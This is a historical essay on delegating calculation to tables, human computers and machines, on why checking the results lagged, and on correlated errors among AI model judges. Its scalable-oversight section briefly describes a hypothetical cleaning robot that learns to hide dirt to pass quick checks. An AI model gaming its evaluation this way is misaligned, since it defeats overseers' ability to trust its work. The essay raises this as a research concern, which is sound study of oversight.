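# Which mental tasks societies handed to machines, and why checking the results lagged

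## Handing a mental task to a machine, and what it takes to check the result

Delegating a mental task means relying on a table, a machine or a program for a result that a person would otherwise have worked out or judged. The practice is much older than the electronic computer. In the seventeenth century, astronomers and navigators took logarithms from printed books instead of calculating them. Since then people have handed over bookkeeping, predicting who will repay a loan, and parts of medical diagnosis and mathematical proof. Verification is any procedure for finding out whether a delegated result is right, before or after somebody uses it. In some fields people relied on delegated results for years before anyone checked them adequately. The same difficulty has now come up with artificial intelligence, where the people responsible often cannot easily judge the output.

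A table of logarithms is the simplest example. The common logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. To multiply 2 by 3, a user looks up 0.30103 and 0.47712, adds them to get 0.77815, and finds the number with that logarithm, which is 6. The user trusts that somebody else, perhaps decades earlier, calculated the entries correctly, but anyone with enough patience can recalculate a doubtful entry. The task has a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that people can observe and compare with a result.

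A credit score is harder to check. *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, defines it as a prediction of someone's credit behaviour, such as how likely they are to repay a loan on time. A company makes the prediction by applying a formula to the person's credit reports. A lender that accepts the score is delegating a judgement that a loan officer used to make. The lender can't check the prediction on the day of the decision, because the outcome isn't known yet. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), an economics paper on how well the scores perform, conventional scores predict whether a borrower will be 90 or more days late on a payment within the next eight quarters. Even a default within that period is weak evidence that the formula is wrong, because a good score only means that default is unlikely, so the formula has to be judged over thousands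 of borrowers.

The last example is a program's proof. Suppose an engineer asks a program whether any setting of 300 switches meets a long list of conditions. If the answer is yes, the program can print the setting and anyone can try it. If the answer is no, the engineer has little reason to trust it without a proof, since there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings and nobody can try them all. The proof may be far too long for a person to read, so the engineer relies on another program to check it. Either some setting works or none does, so a ground truth exists, but nobody can look it up.

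In all three examples, delegation is worthwhile because each extra result costs almost nothing. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) notes that a scoring system is expensive to develop, but running it on a few million cases costs little more than running it on a few hundred. The cost of having people check the results rises with the number of cases.

### Five ways to check a result

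The simplest way to check a result is to do the work again. This requires someone who can do it and takes about as much effort as the original work, which cancels the saving that made delegation attractive, so in practice people repeat only a sample. Repetition suits tasks with a fixed answer, such as adding a column of numbers, where two people should agree to the last digit. It suits judgement less well. A loan officer who reviews an application may disagree with a scoring formula only because the two weigh things differently, so the disagreement does not show which is right. The Federal Reserve explains that an officer may reject an application at the first requirement it fails, while in a formula strength in one area can offset weakness in another. The officer, however, has a chance to notice a mistake in the credit record itself.

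Comparing the result with a second source takes much less work, but often no second source exists. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, discusses what software testers call the oracle problem, which is that testing a program by running it requires some other way of knowing the correct output. Most business spreadsheets have no such check, because nobody did a comparable calculation before the spreadsheet existed. Sometimes a checker can build the missing source. *Credit Scores* did this by training a machine-learning model on credit-report data and comparing its rankings with those of a widely used score. It concluded that the score puts 41% of consumers in a risk category that does not fit their actual probability of default. A difference between two rankings doesn't show which one is wrong, so the case against the score rests on what borrowers went on to do.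 Among people with a subprime score, 22% had default behaviour typical of the next better category. The second source also has to be independent, because a table that a printer copied from another table will repeat its errors.

A checker can also test a property that any right answer must have, without knowing the answer. Casting out nines, long taught in schools, is one such test. To check that 347 × 28 = 9,716, the checker adds up the digits of each number until one digit remains. 347 gives 5 and 28 gives 1, and 5 × 1 = 5. The digits of 9,716 also reduce to 5, so the product passes. The test takes seconds, but it lets through any error that is a multiple of nine, including every swap of two digits, so 9,761 would also pass. A logarithm table allows a similar test, since the entry for 6 must equal the sum of the entries for 2 and 3, apart from rounding in the last digit.

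Properties like these are necessary for a right answer but not sufficient. Computer scientists have found stronger checks. A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate that makes the answer easy to verify. If a program reports that two colours are not enough to colour the points of a network so that linked points always differ, it can add a closed loop with an odd number of links. Anyone can trace the loop, count the links and see that the program is right. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) recounts how the developers of LEDA, a software library for such problems, adopted the idea around 1995 and reimplemented all their algorithms to return certificates.

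Most of the effort goes into design, because somebody has to find a certificate that a program can produce and a simple checker can test, and these two aims can conflict. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes the trade-off for programs that solve switch-setting problems like the engineer's. Early proof formats were very easy to check but hard to produce, while most modern ones are easy to produce and harder to check. The checker can also be wrong. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) reports that researchers found a flaw in one of LEDA's checkers when they formally verified them, although LEDA's developers had argued that the checkers were simple enough to be assumed correct. The flawed checker was supposed to confirm that a program had picked out a valid set of links from a network, but it never tested whether those links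 were in the network.

Waiting for the outcome works where later events show whether a result was right. It requires records that link each prediction to what happened afterwards. It also takes time, and wrong results can do damage in the meantime. One full test of a credit score takes two years, and by then conditions may have changed. The accuracy of the score that *Credit Scores* examined dropped notably during the crisis of 2007–2009. Many failures must also accumulate before anyone can learn much from them. The Federal Reserve cites a traditional rule of thumb that just building a default model takes at least 1,500 bad accounts. Some outcomes are never observed, since a lender does not find out whether the applicants it turned away would have paid. An error in a logarithm may have no recognisable outcome beyond making someone's calculation slightly wrong.

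The remaining way to check is to inspect the method, by reading the formulas, code or assumptions instead of looking at results. One inspection covers every later result, as long as the method stays the same and the inputs are sound. Inspection takes expertise and access, and access is often missing. Credit-scoring formulas, for example, are proprietary, and US law requires the companies to disclose the four most important factors but no performance figures. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also warns that vendors may not give banks the code, data or methodology behind the models they buy.

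Inspection is also slow. In an experiment that Panko ran in 1999, students took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet controls, cites this figure as a reason to work in small modules. At that pace, a workbook with 1,000 different formulas would take each inspector 37 hours, and the paper estimates that one round would find only 60% to 80% of the errors. Panko cites figures showing that professional programmers cut errors from 2–5% of lines of code to 0.1–0.3% through repeated rounds of testing, but this testing takes up 25% to 40% of their development time. He found such testing extremely rare among business spreadsheet users. They commonly ask a colleague to check whether the spreadsheet looks reasonable, but Panko knows of no evidence that this substantially reduces errors.

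### Why checkers need to miss different things

No single check catches everything, so it makes sense to use several. How much that helps depends on whether the checks are independent, meaning that their failures are unrelated to the failures of the work they check. A shared error is a mistake that the worker and the checker, or several workers, all make, so their agreement hides it.

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, an error gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses are errors that everyone misses. Those make up 5% of all errors, and they survive however many people look. Each checker also misses another 5% in an unrelated way, which is about one in nineteen of the remaining errors, and the chance that all three miss the same one of these is tiny (0.95 × 0.0526³, or about 0.01%).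 The total is 5.01%, some fifty times worse than before. Adding checkers barely helps:

| Number of checkers | Errors that all miss, if misses are unrelated | Errors that all miss, if half of each checker's misses are common to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

Real checkers behave somewhat like the right-hand column. In Panko's 1999 experiment, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet. If their misses had been unrelated, teams of three would have found about 95%, since 0.37³ is roughly 0.05, but they found 83%. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) makes it less likely that working in groups caused the shortfall. The students in that study worked alone, and the researchers later combined the results of every possible group of three. These groups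 found only 81% on average, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

The same thing happens with AI models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice would give a third. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put the loss into a formula for models that act as judges of other models' answers. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much statistical evidence as

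n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0 all n count in full, and with ρ = 1 they count as one. Ten judges with a measured correlation of 0.21 came to about 3.5. For three leading models from three different companies the correlation was 0.56, and they all made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. (The half-shared misses in the table correspond to a correlation of about 0.47, so the example is not an extreme one.) A worse checker with different blind spots can therefore be worth having. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%.

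Organisations usually mean something slightly different by independence. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, reviewers should be independent enough to stay objective, which depends on whom they answer to. But a reviewer with no stake in the result may still have learned from the same textbook as the person who produced it, and so make the same mistakes. The guidance covers that danger under another heading, as a risk banks should consider when several models rely on common assumptions, data or methods.

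### How to date the lag

Lag is the time between general reliance on a delegated result and the routine use of a check adequate to that reliance. Measuring it requires two dates for each historical case. The first date is when people in a field began ordinarily using the results without working them out themselves, which is usually well after the invention. Credit scoring emerged in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve, but most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers were not using it until the end of the 1970s. The second date is when checking became ordinary practice, rather than when someone first proposed or tried it. How much checking is adequate depends on the consequences of an error, so a machine that delivers radiation needs a stricter test than a shopkeeper's sums.

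Official rules are only weak evidence that a check has become routine. Under the 2026 bank guidance, validation, which includes testing a model on cases not used to build it, generally comes before first use. But a bank with an urgent business need may use the model first, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The guidance does not cover generative AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the regulators that issued the guidance, promises a request for information on how banks use such systems. Both dates therefore call for judgement, and it is often more honest to give a range of years than a single one. The lag can be zero, if a good check came with the results, or it may not have ended yet.

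### Scalable oversight

The problem is now called scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that their human supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers would like to train it on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example. They instead use signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may then learn to cover dirt up. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones. The limit in their example was the supervisor's time, and later definitions add the supervisor's ability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the task as reliably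 supervising systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. When they do, the evaluator cannot check a result by redoing the work and has a harder time inspecting the method. Researchers have proposed several protocols and made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

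## Printed mathematical tables, 1628 to 1834

For almost 300 years, nearly every printed table of logarithms was derived from two books. In 1624 the English mathematician Henry Briggs published fourteen-figure logarithms of the numbers up to 20,000 and from 90,000 to 100,000. Adriaan Vlacq filled the gap in 1628 with a ten-figure table, published at Gouda in the Netherlands. Campbell-Kelly (1987), in *Charles Babbage's table of logarithms (1827)*, explains that later compilers did not repeat the calculations because they took so much labour. They corrected the existing logarithms, usually shortened them to seven figures, and reprinted them.

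Surveyors measured angles in the field and used logarithms to turn them into distances. Thomas Colby, the officer in charge of the survey of Ireland, wanted about 250 sets of seven-figure tables for his teams. Insurers needed tables of interest, annuities and survival to each age. When the mathematician Charles Babbage became actuary to a new life assurance company in 1824, one of his first jobs was to draw up a life table. He had two people each calculate most of his insurance tables independently, a common precaution, but both copies went missing. He paid to have the work redone, but had only some of the tables calculated twice.

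Navigators had the most at stake. The difference in longitude between a ship and Greenwich is the difference between their local times, so a sailor needs to know the time at Greenwich. The Moon can serve as the clock, because its distance from a given star changes steadily and, after some corrections, is the same for observers everywhere at any moment. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne found his longitude this way to within 1½° on a voyage to St Helena in 1761, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. Dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading, could be 10° out. But predicting the Moon's distance for Greenwich took over four hours of calculation. The historian Mary Croarken explains in *Resurrection*, the bulletin of the Computer Conservation Society, that printed predictions cut the work to 30 minutes. The printed tables cost six shillings a year, while a watch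 that kept Greenwich time at sea cost about £200.

### The *Nautical Almanac* and its comparers

Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal in 1765 and published the first *Nautical Almanac*, for 1767. It gave lunar distances for every three hours. He paid human computers, people who calculated by fixed rules, to work these out at home across England. Several were clergymen and many were schoolmasters. A single entry could take 12 look-ups in other tables and 14 steps of arithmetic. At worst, one wrong digit could put a ship's calculated position off by 60 miles.

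Maskelyne hired two computers for each half of the year and a "comparer" to check them, according to an account of the computer Mary Edwards by Colonial Williamsburg, a history museum. Her husband John officially held the job from 1773. After he died in 1784, it turned out that she had been doing nearly all of the calculating, and Maskelyne kept sending her work. The mistake about who made the tables had done no harm because he had been checking the tables themselves.

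The two computers duplicated only part of the work. For the Moon's position, one calculated the figure for every noon and the other, known as the anti-computer, for every midnight. The comparer merged the two lists in order and took differences, subtracting each entry from the next, then doing the same to the resulting column, for six rounds. The Moon moves smoothly, so the last column should be regular, and a single wrong entry disturbs it. With the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49, for example, the first differences are 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, and the second differences are all 2. If someone writes 17 for 16, the second differences become 2, 3, 0, 3 and 2. By the sixth round, an error of 1 changes the middle affected entry by 20. The merged list would also zigzag if one computer's figures were always slightly too high.

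Once the positions passed, the computers filled in those for the hours between and worked out the lunar distances. The comparer checked their results against each other and calculated some typical values separately.

All this depended on the two computers working apart. Computers who worked independently made different mistakes, so a comparer expected some disagreement between their tables. In 1770 the comparer, Malachy Hitchins, noticed that the tables from Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins were much too similar. The two men lived in London, went to the same coffee house and had been copying each other's work. Croarken reports that Maskelyne dismissed them both, demanded money for the trouble they had caused Hitchins, and afterwards tried to pair computers who lived far from each other.

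Maskelyne sent all his computers the same books, so even those who lived far apart could look up the same wrong figure and agree. In 1834 the science lecturer Dionysius Lardner reported in *The Calculating Engine* that the astronomer Francis Baily had found more than 500 errors in the solar and lunar tables on which the almanac had long been based. Maskelyne also compared his almanac every year with its French counterpart, the *Connaissance des temps*, but that check may have been weaker than it looked, since agreement proves little if one almanac copied the other. In 1774 a critic calling himself "A Sea Officer" charged that the British had copied the French, while a 2012 blog post from Royal Museums Greenwich suggests that the French copied the British.

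Still, the almanac had an excellent reputation for accuracy in Maskelyne's lifetime, and the French one usually turned out to have more errors. The system seems to have depended on him. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the work appears to have suffered after his death in 1811. Parliament overhauled its management in 1818, but controversy continued until the astronomer William Stratford took charge in 1831.

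### Prony's hundred computers

In the 1790s the French government set out to replace the old logarithm tables. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the project, divided the work as a manufacturer would. By Lardner's account, half a dozen eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, and eight or ten others turned these into starting numbers. Nearly a hundred computers did the rest by the method of differences, which produces a table by repeated addition. Maskelyne's computers had each carried out a whole calculation, but Prony's hardly needed to know what they were calculating. Lardner noted that those who understood nothing beyond addition made the fewest errors.

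At least two people calculated each number separately, and Prony's staff took matching results as proof that the number was right. The finished tables filled seventeen folio volumes of manuscript. Then the French paper currency collapsed, the printer could not fulfil his contract, and the volumes stayed in Paris unpublished. Most people who used logarithms still had only Vlacq's figures.

### Lardner's count of errors

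To show how bad the existing tables were, Lardner took forty volumes at random from a private collection of 140, which Campbell-Kelly thinks was almost certainly Babbage's, and counted the mistakes listed in their errata. He found more than 3,700, or about 93 per volume. He also cited a reader who had found over a thousand errors in the first edition of the tables that the British government published for use with the *Nautical Almanac*, and an official set of tables for correcting lunar distances that came with seven folio pages of errata, which themselves contained errors.

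In *Automatic Computation*, the historian Doron Swade objects that other historians have taken Lardner's article too much at face value. Lardner was promoting Babbage's proposed calculating engine, and a scandal about errors made the engine look necessary. The article grew out of lectures he gave in the industrial cities of northern England in early 1834. His hosts worried that the subject was too hard for a popular audience, so he played down the mathematics and dwelt on the mistakes. Swade adds that Lardner ignored how tables improved over decades as readers found errors and later editions removed them.

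The objection has force, because an acknowledged erratum is an error that somebody has already caught. The count also gives no error rate, since Lardner did not say how many figures the forty volumes held. Babbage himself wrote in the 1830s that tables printed from permanent plates might "by the gradual extirpation of error, at last become perfect". Over some seventy years and many thousands of copies, nobody found a fault in one small five-figure table by the French astronomer Lalande.

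But people using the tables did not find every error. Michael Taylor's logarithms of 1792 were among the most reliable of their day. A French calculator was preparing a similar work at the same time, without knowing about Taylor's, and decided not to publish when he learned of it. His manuscript eventually reached Babbage. Since neither man could have copied the other, comparing the two works was a real test, and it revealed nineteen errors in Taylor's. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 printed the corrections, forty years after Taylor's book came out. The largest errors were 1,000 units in the last place, enough to make a calculated distance wrong by about 23 centimetres per kilometre.

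Lardner examined all nineteen errors. One was a 9 printed upside down as a 6. The other eighteen came from carrying, the step in addition where a 1 passes to the next column. Taylor's computers calculated some entries by adding to the previous one, so a single slip could spoil several entries. A forgotten carry in the sine of 25° 5′ 4″ spoiled that entry and the next five. Lardner traced the eighteen errors to twelve slips, six where the computer forgot to carry and six where he carried when nothing was due.

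Corrections to the tables also contained errors. A list of errata gave the wrong angle in a correction for the cosine of 14° 18′ 3″. The almanac for 1833 tried to fix the angle but printed 14° 18′ 2″. Lardner observed that the almanac for 1836 would need an "Erratum of the Erratum of the Errata".

### Six errors from 1628

Babbage had already tried to produce an error-free table by hand. For Colby's survey, he had a printer set a new seven-figure table directly from Callet's French one, and between them he and Colby had the proofs read nine times against other published tables. Lardner reports that the last reading before the printer cast the metal plates found 32 errors, and that readings from the plates found 8 more. Campbell-Kelly recounts that the printer went bankrupt midway and that Colby finished supervising the work from a tent on an Irish mountain. The later pages got less attention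 than Babbage had intended. Twentieth-century compilers found some 450 last-figure errors among the numbers above 100,000, but still called the table one of the most accurate ever printed.

During these readings Babbage noticed that several of the older tables were wrong in the same places. He looked up the same numbers in other tables and traced six errors back to Vlacq. *A reconstruction of Charles Babbage's table of logarithms (1827)* (Roegel, 2012) reprints the notice in which Babbage listed them.

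| Number | Vlacq's logarithm, 1628 | Correct logarithm | Vlacq's, rounded to seven places | Correct, rounded to seven places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24,626 | 4.3913939751 | 4.3913938751 | 4.3913940 | 4.3913939 |
| 38,962 | 4.5906413420 | 4.5906412420 | 4.5906413 | 4.5906412 |
| 57,628 | 4.7606335875 | 4.7606335475 | 4.7606336 | 4.7606335 |
| 57,629 | 4.7606410436 | 4.7606410836 | 4.7606410 | 4.7606411 |
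| 63,747 | 4.8044597412 | 4.8044597512 | 4.8044597 | 4.8044598 |
| 67,951 | 4.8321958424 | 4.8321958524 | 4.8321958 | 4.8321959 |

Babbage blamed the printer for the first two. The next two are adjacent on the page, where a 4 and an 8 had fallen out during printing and somebody had put each piece of type back in the other's place. He thought the last two were probably mistakes in calculation. The last four errors are all in the eighth decimal place, which a seven-place table leaves out, but each changes how the seventh is rounded. The compilers therefore passed on the effect of these errors without printing the wrong eighth digits.

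Lardner wrote that thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 "all agreed in these six errors", as did two sets from Paris and one each from Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. He overstated the number of London sets. Babbage's list shows that Taylor's tables and three editions of Charles Hutton's had the first two of the six numbers right, so at most nine of the thirteen can have had all six wrong. Only Babbage's own table, Vega's Leipzig tables and the recent printings of Callet were free of the six errors.

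The Royal Society in London also owned a set of logarithms in Chinese characters, with no title page and no sign that it was derived from another work. Babbage checked the six numbers, found the same six errors, and correctly concluded that the Chinese tables came from Vlacq. Roegel (2012), in *Vlacq's tables in Chinese*, dates them to about 1721 and finds that Jesuit missionaries in Beijing produced or supervised them. In 1794 Vega had already described the Beijing edition as a reprint of Vlacq.

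Compilers had generally assumed that a number must be right if several tables agreed on it, because two people calculating separately were unlikely to make the same mistake. But copied tables agreed without anyone having repeated the calculation. A surveyor who looked up 57,629 in a dozen books would find the same error in each, introduced by accident in a Gouda printing shop.

Comparing tables could also reintroduce errors. The first three readings of Babbage's proofs used tables already corrected from Vega, and the logarithm of 24,626 correctly ended in 3939. A different group of readers used uncorrected copies for the next three readings and wrongly changed the ending to 3940. The printer cast the plates with the wrong figure, and readers caught the error again in later readings. The Astronomical Society's published summary of Babbage's notice included a list of corrections for owners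 of the tables, but its value for 24,626 also ended in 3940.

Nine readings of Babbage's table also failed to find every mistake that had come down from Vlacq. In *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, a letter to an insurance journal, Edward Sang describes another misprint, in the logarithm of 52,943, which was still in the table's 1841 edition. It was also in Callet, Taylor and Hutton, three of the works Babbage's readers had used for comparison. Sang had offered a free copy of his own new table to anyone who found an error in it, and a reader in Milwaukee claimed one by citing this number.

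Sometimes a correction was published but did not reach the next compiler. The *Opus Palatinum*, a collection of trigonometric tables from 1596, had errors throughout its first 86 pages. The mathematician Pitiscus recalculated those pages and published them in 1607, but by then most copies of the original had been sold. In 1778 a compiler in Berlin reprinted the whole faulty section because the copy in his library was uncorrected.

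### When separate computers agreed on a wrong number

With copying ruled out, agreement between computers should be strong evidence that an entry is correct. If two computers each get 1% of entries wrong, and each mistake is equally likely to produce any of fifty wrong numbers, both will give the same wrong number about once in 500,000 entries. Prony's tables covered the logarithms of 200,000 numbers, so this would probably not happen at all in them, and three computers would almost never all give the same wrong number.

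But Lardner wrote that on many occasions three or more of Prony's human computers, working separately, returned the same wrong result. He gave no example and did not say how he knew, so it is uncertain how often this happened. Stratford had seen the same thing more than once at the *Nautical Almanac*.

The case of the star χ Cephei is much better documented, because Baily published it. Two people separately calculated the star's right ascension, its east–west position in the sky, for the Astronomical Society's catalogue, and their answers matched in every figure. Stratford then examined the catalogue and passed the entry. Baily noticed something that did not fit and suspected a mistake, but when he recalculated the position himself, he got the same wrong number. He discovered by accident, while going over his work a second time, that he had repeated the original error.

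Lardner did not explain what the error was. But computers who follow the same instructions with the same reference books meet the same difficult steps, and if one step makes a particular mistake likely, many of them will make it. Taylor's errors fit this explanation, since eighteen of the nineteen came from a single operation. Separating the computers, as Maskelyne did after 1770, stops them from copying each other but does not change the habits they share. Lardner advised having them use different methods as well, so that a step that causes mistakes in one calculation might not occur in the other. Baily knew that something was wrong with χ Cephei but still made the same mistake, because he repeated the calculation in the same way.

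### Dating the lag

The *Nautical Almanac* had almost no lag between use and checking. Navigators could use its lunar distances from 1767, and Maskelyne's comparers checked them from the beginning, although the quality of the work declined between 1811 and 1831.

Adequate checking of logarithm tables came long after people began to rely on them. General reliance on Vlacq dates from the 1630s, since two London compilers had already reprinted his figures by 1633. When checking became adequate depends on how much accuracy a user needed. An error of one unit in the seventh place changes a calculated distance by about a quarter of a millimetre per kilometre, which no surveyor would notice. By that standard Babbage's nine readings were adequate, but they were exceptional, and Lardner thought it too much to expect other publishers to do the same. For ordinary seven-figure work, adequate checking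 therefore began no earlier than the late 1820s, a lag of about two centuries.

The delay was even longer for the full ten-figure table. In 1874 Sang, in *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms*, compared his own new calculations with Vlacq's entries from 20,000 to 30,000. He found 42 errors, all but one of which remained in Vega's supposedly revised edition. Six were in the logarithms of numbers ending in zero, such as 20,280. The logarithm of 20,280 is exactly 1 more than the logarithm of 2,028, which Vlacq had printed correctly earlier in the same book. Anyone could have found the mistake during the previous 246 years by comparing the two pages and adding 1.

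## Calculating machines and punched cards, 1822 to 1950

Errors in Vlacq's tables lasted so long partly because checking a table properly took nearly as much labour as making one. A machine that reduced the labour of calculating might also reduce the labour of checking, since both jobs use the method of differences. Maskelyne's comparers used it to find errors, and Prony's computers used it to fill in tables.

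### The method of differences

The fourth powers of the whole numbers are 1, 16, 81, 256, 625 and so on. If you subtract each from the next, and keep doing the same to the results, every number is 24 after four rounds. Each round lowers the highest power in the formula by one, and 24 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A printer might mistakenly set 626 instead of 625.

| | Correct table | Table with the misprint |
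| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth powers | 1, 16, 81, 256, 625, 1296, 2401, 4096, 6561 | 1, 16, 81, 256, 626, 1296, 2401, 4096, 6561 |
| First differences | 15, 65, 175, 369, 671, 1105, 1695, 2465 | 15, 65, 175, 370, 670, 1105, 1695, 2465 |
| Second differences | 50, 110, 194, 302, 434, 590, 770 | 50, 110, 195, 300, 435, 590, 770 |
| Third differences | 60, 84, 108, 132, 156, 180 | 60, 85, 105, 135, 155, 180 |
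| Fourth differences | 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 | 25, 20, 30, 20, 25 |

The fourth differences are now off by 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1. The largest of these errors lines up with the entry that contains the mistake, and dividing it by 6 gives the mistake's size. The checker can then correct the table without calculating any fourth powers.

Running the procedure backwards produces the table. To get from 9⁴ to 10⁴, the table-maker adds 24 to the last third difference, 180, which gives 204. Adding 204 to 770 gives 974, adding 974 to 2,465 gives 3,439, and adding 3,439 to 6,561 gives 10,000. Logarithms and sines never settle to a constant difference, but a formula made of powers comes close enough over a short stretch, so table-makers worked on one stretch at a time.

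As a check, the method tests only whether a table is smooth. If someone starts a table of fourth powers with a first difference of 16 instead of 15, the table runs 1, 17, 83, 259, 629. The error grows by one at every entry, but the fourth differences are still all 24. A wrong formula can also pass, since x⁴ + x³ has fourth differences of 24 too. Rounding can mask small errors, because rounded entries alone can shift a fourth difference by up to 8 units in the last place, while a one-unit mistake shifts it by at most 6.

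### Babbage's engine

In 1821 Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing two sets of calculations made by separate human computers for the Astronomical Society. The results repeatedly differed, and Babbage later recalled wishing that the calculations "had been executed by steam". By 1822 he had a small working model. In a note reprinted in *Babbage's Calculating Engines* (2010), he wrote that it handled two orders of differences and produced tables of squares, and of x² + x + 41, almost as fast as an assistant could write them down.

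De Mol and Durand-Richard (2016) point out in *Calculating Machines and numerical tables* that the full Difference Engine would have done the work of Prony's lowest rank of computers. One column of number wheels held the current entry, the next held the first difference, and so on. The machine added each column to its neighbour. People also made mistakes when they copied the results, set them in type and read the proofs, so Babbage wanted the engine to make its own moulds for printing plates. Once the starting values were entered, nobody would need to copy or typeset a figure by hand. In 1822 he promised that machine-set type would remove "the possibility of error" from printed copies (quoted in Collier and MacLachlan, *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection*).

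Babbage did not assume that a machine would always be right. Swade describes the guards in Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage designed in the late 1840s. At set points in each cycle, wedges slide between the teeth of the number wheels and push any slightly displaced wheel back into position. If a wheel is more than 2¼ degrees out, the wedge hits a tooth and the engine jams. Babbage boasted that the engine would "calculate rightly or not at all", but this applied only to the movement of the wheels. If an operator set 16 instead of 15 at the start, the engine would print a wrong table without jamming.

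Babbage never finished an engine. His engineer, Joseph Clement, stopped work in 1833 in a dispute over payment, when about half of the first engine's 25,000 parts had been made. The Whipple Museum's *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine* puts the bill at over £17,000 by 1842, when the government formally withdrew from the project. The Science Museum in London completed Difference Engine No. 2 from Babbage's drawings in 2002.

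### The Scheutz engine and the case against it

Georg Scheutz, a Stockholm publisher, read about the engine in a book by Babbage and in Lardner's article of 1834, and built a rough model from wood, wire and cardboard. Scheutz's son Edvard began a metal version in 1837, at about sixteen, and by 1843 it could print its own results (Merzbach 1977, *Georg Scheutz and the First Printing Calculator*). A commission of the Swedish Academy of Sciences, which included the astronomer Nils Selander, tested it and reported that it worked. But when Scheutz asked the Crown for money to build a full-sized engine, the Academy would not promise that the benefit would match the cost, and the government turned him down.

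Scheutz later won a grant, and father and son finished the engine in 1853. The Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, bought it in 1856, and the Registrar-General's Office in London used a copy. Wilkes (1991) writes in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines* that both machines performed as intended but did not revolutionise table-making. The one in Albany did contract work for the American *Nautical Almanac* in 1858, then stood mostly idle after a quarrel drove out the astronomer in charge. Inventors in Sweden, the United States and Germany built other difference engines later in the century, but only one of each.

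Swade names three experts who rejected the engines as a way of making tables: Selander, the Astronomer Royal George Airy, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. The Swedish Academy objected to the cost, an argument that would have been persuasive in England and France too. A logarithm does not change, so once a good table exists, a publisher can correct and reprint it for far less than the price of an engine. The *Report of a Committee appointed by the Council of the Royal Society*, on Scheutz's machine, also distinguished between working out isolated results and tabulating a whole series of values from one formula. The engine could help only with the second, and most everyday calculation was of the first kind. Swade thinks Lardner damaged the case for the engine by presenting it mainly as a cure for errors, which left its supporters defending their weakest argument. Babbage was more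 excited by the new mathematics that a machine might make possible.

### Comrie's accounting machines

The *Nautical Almanac* needed new tables every year. Leslie Comrie, an astronomer from New Zealand, joined its office in 1926, ran it from 1930 to 1936, and mechanised the work. He looked for ordinary office machines, designed for bookkeeping, that could do astronomical calculations, rather than building a calculating engine.

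Comrie's largest project was calculating the Moon's position. The astronomer E. W. Brown had broken the Moon's motion into many repeating terms. To find its position on a given date, a human computer looked up the value of every term and added them. Comrie's staff punched the values of each term onto a pack of cards. For each half-day, an operator took the next card from every pack, a tabulator added the values and printed the total, and a sorter returned the cards to their packs for reuse. Columbia University Computing History's *L.J. Comrie* quotes his figures of half a million cards, with 20 million holes, for the Moon's main terms from 1935 to 2000. The machine work cost less than £1,500, against an estimated £6,000 by hand.

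Checking became mechanical soon afterwards. In 1933 the office began using an accounting machine made by the National company, with up to six registers that could pass numbers to one another. It could build a table from sixth differences or print a table's differences up to the fifth. Comrie reported that the company had unintentionally made a Babbage engine. Sadler, an astronomer who joined Comrie's staff in 1930 and later succeeded him, wrote in his memoir, *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* (2008), that the machine "transformed the methods of checking and calculation". The Admiralty was slow to approve the purchase, so Comrie persuaded the British Association for the Advancement of Science to buy the machine for its own tables, keep it in his office and let his staff use it when it was free.

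Some of the office's mistakes were of the smooth kind that differencing misses. In 1925 the almanac moved the start of its day from noon to midnight, while the older tables still counted from noon. Sadler recalls that, despite elaborate warnings, people occasionally applied the twelve-hour correction with the wrong sign. If someone did this throughout a column, every entry would be wrong but the differences would show no irregularity.

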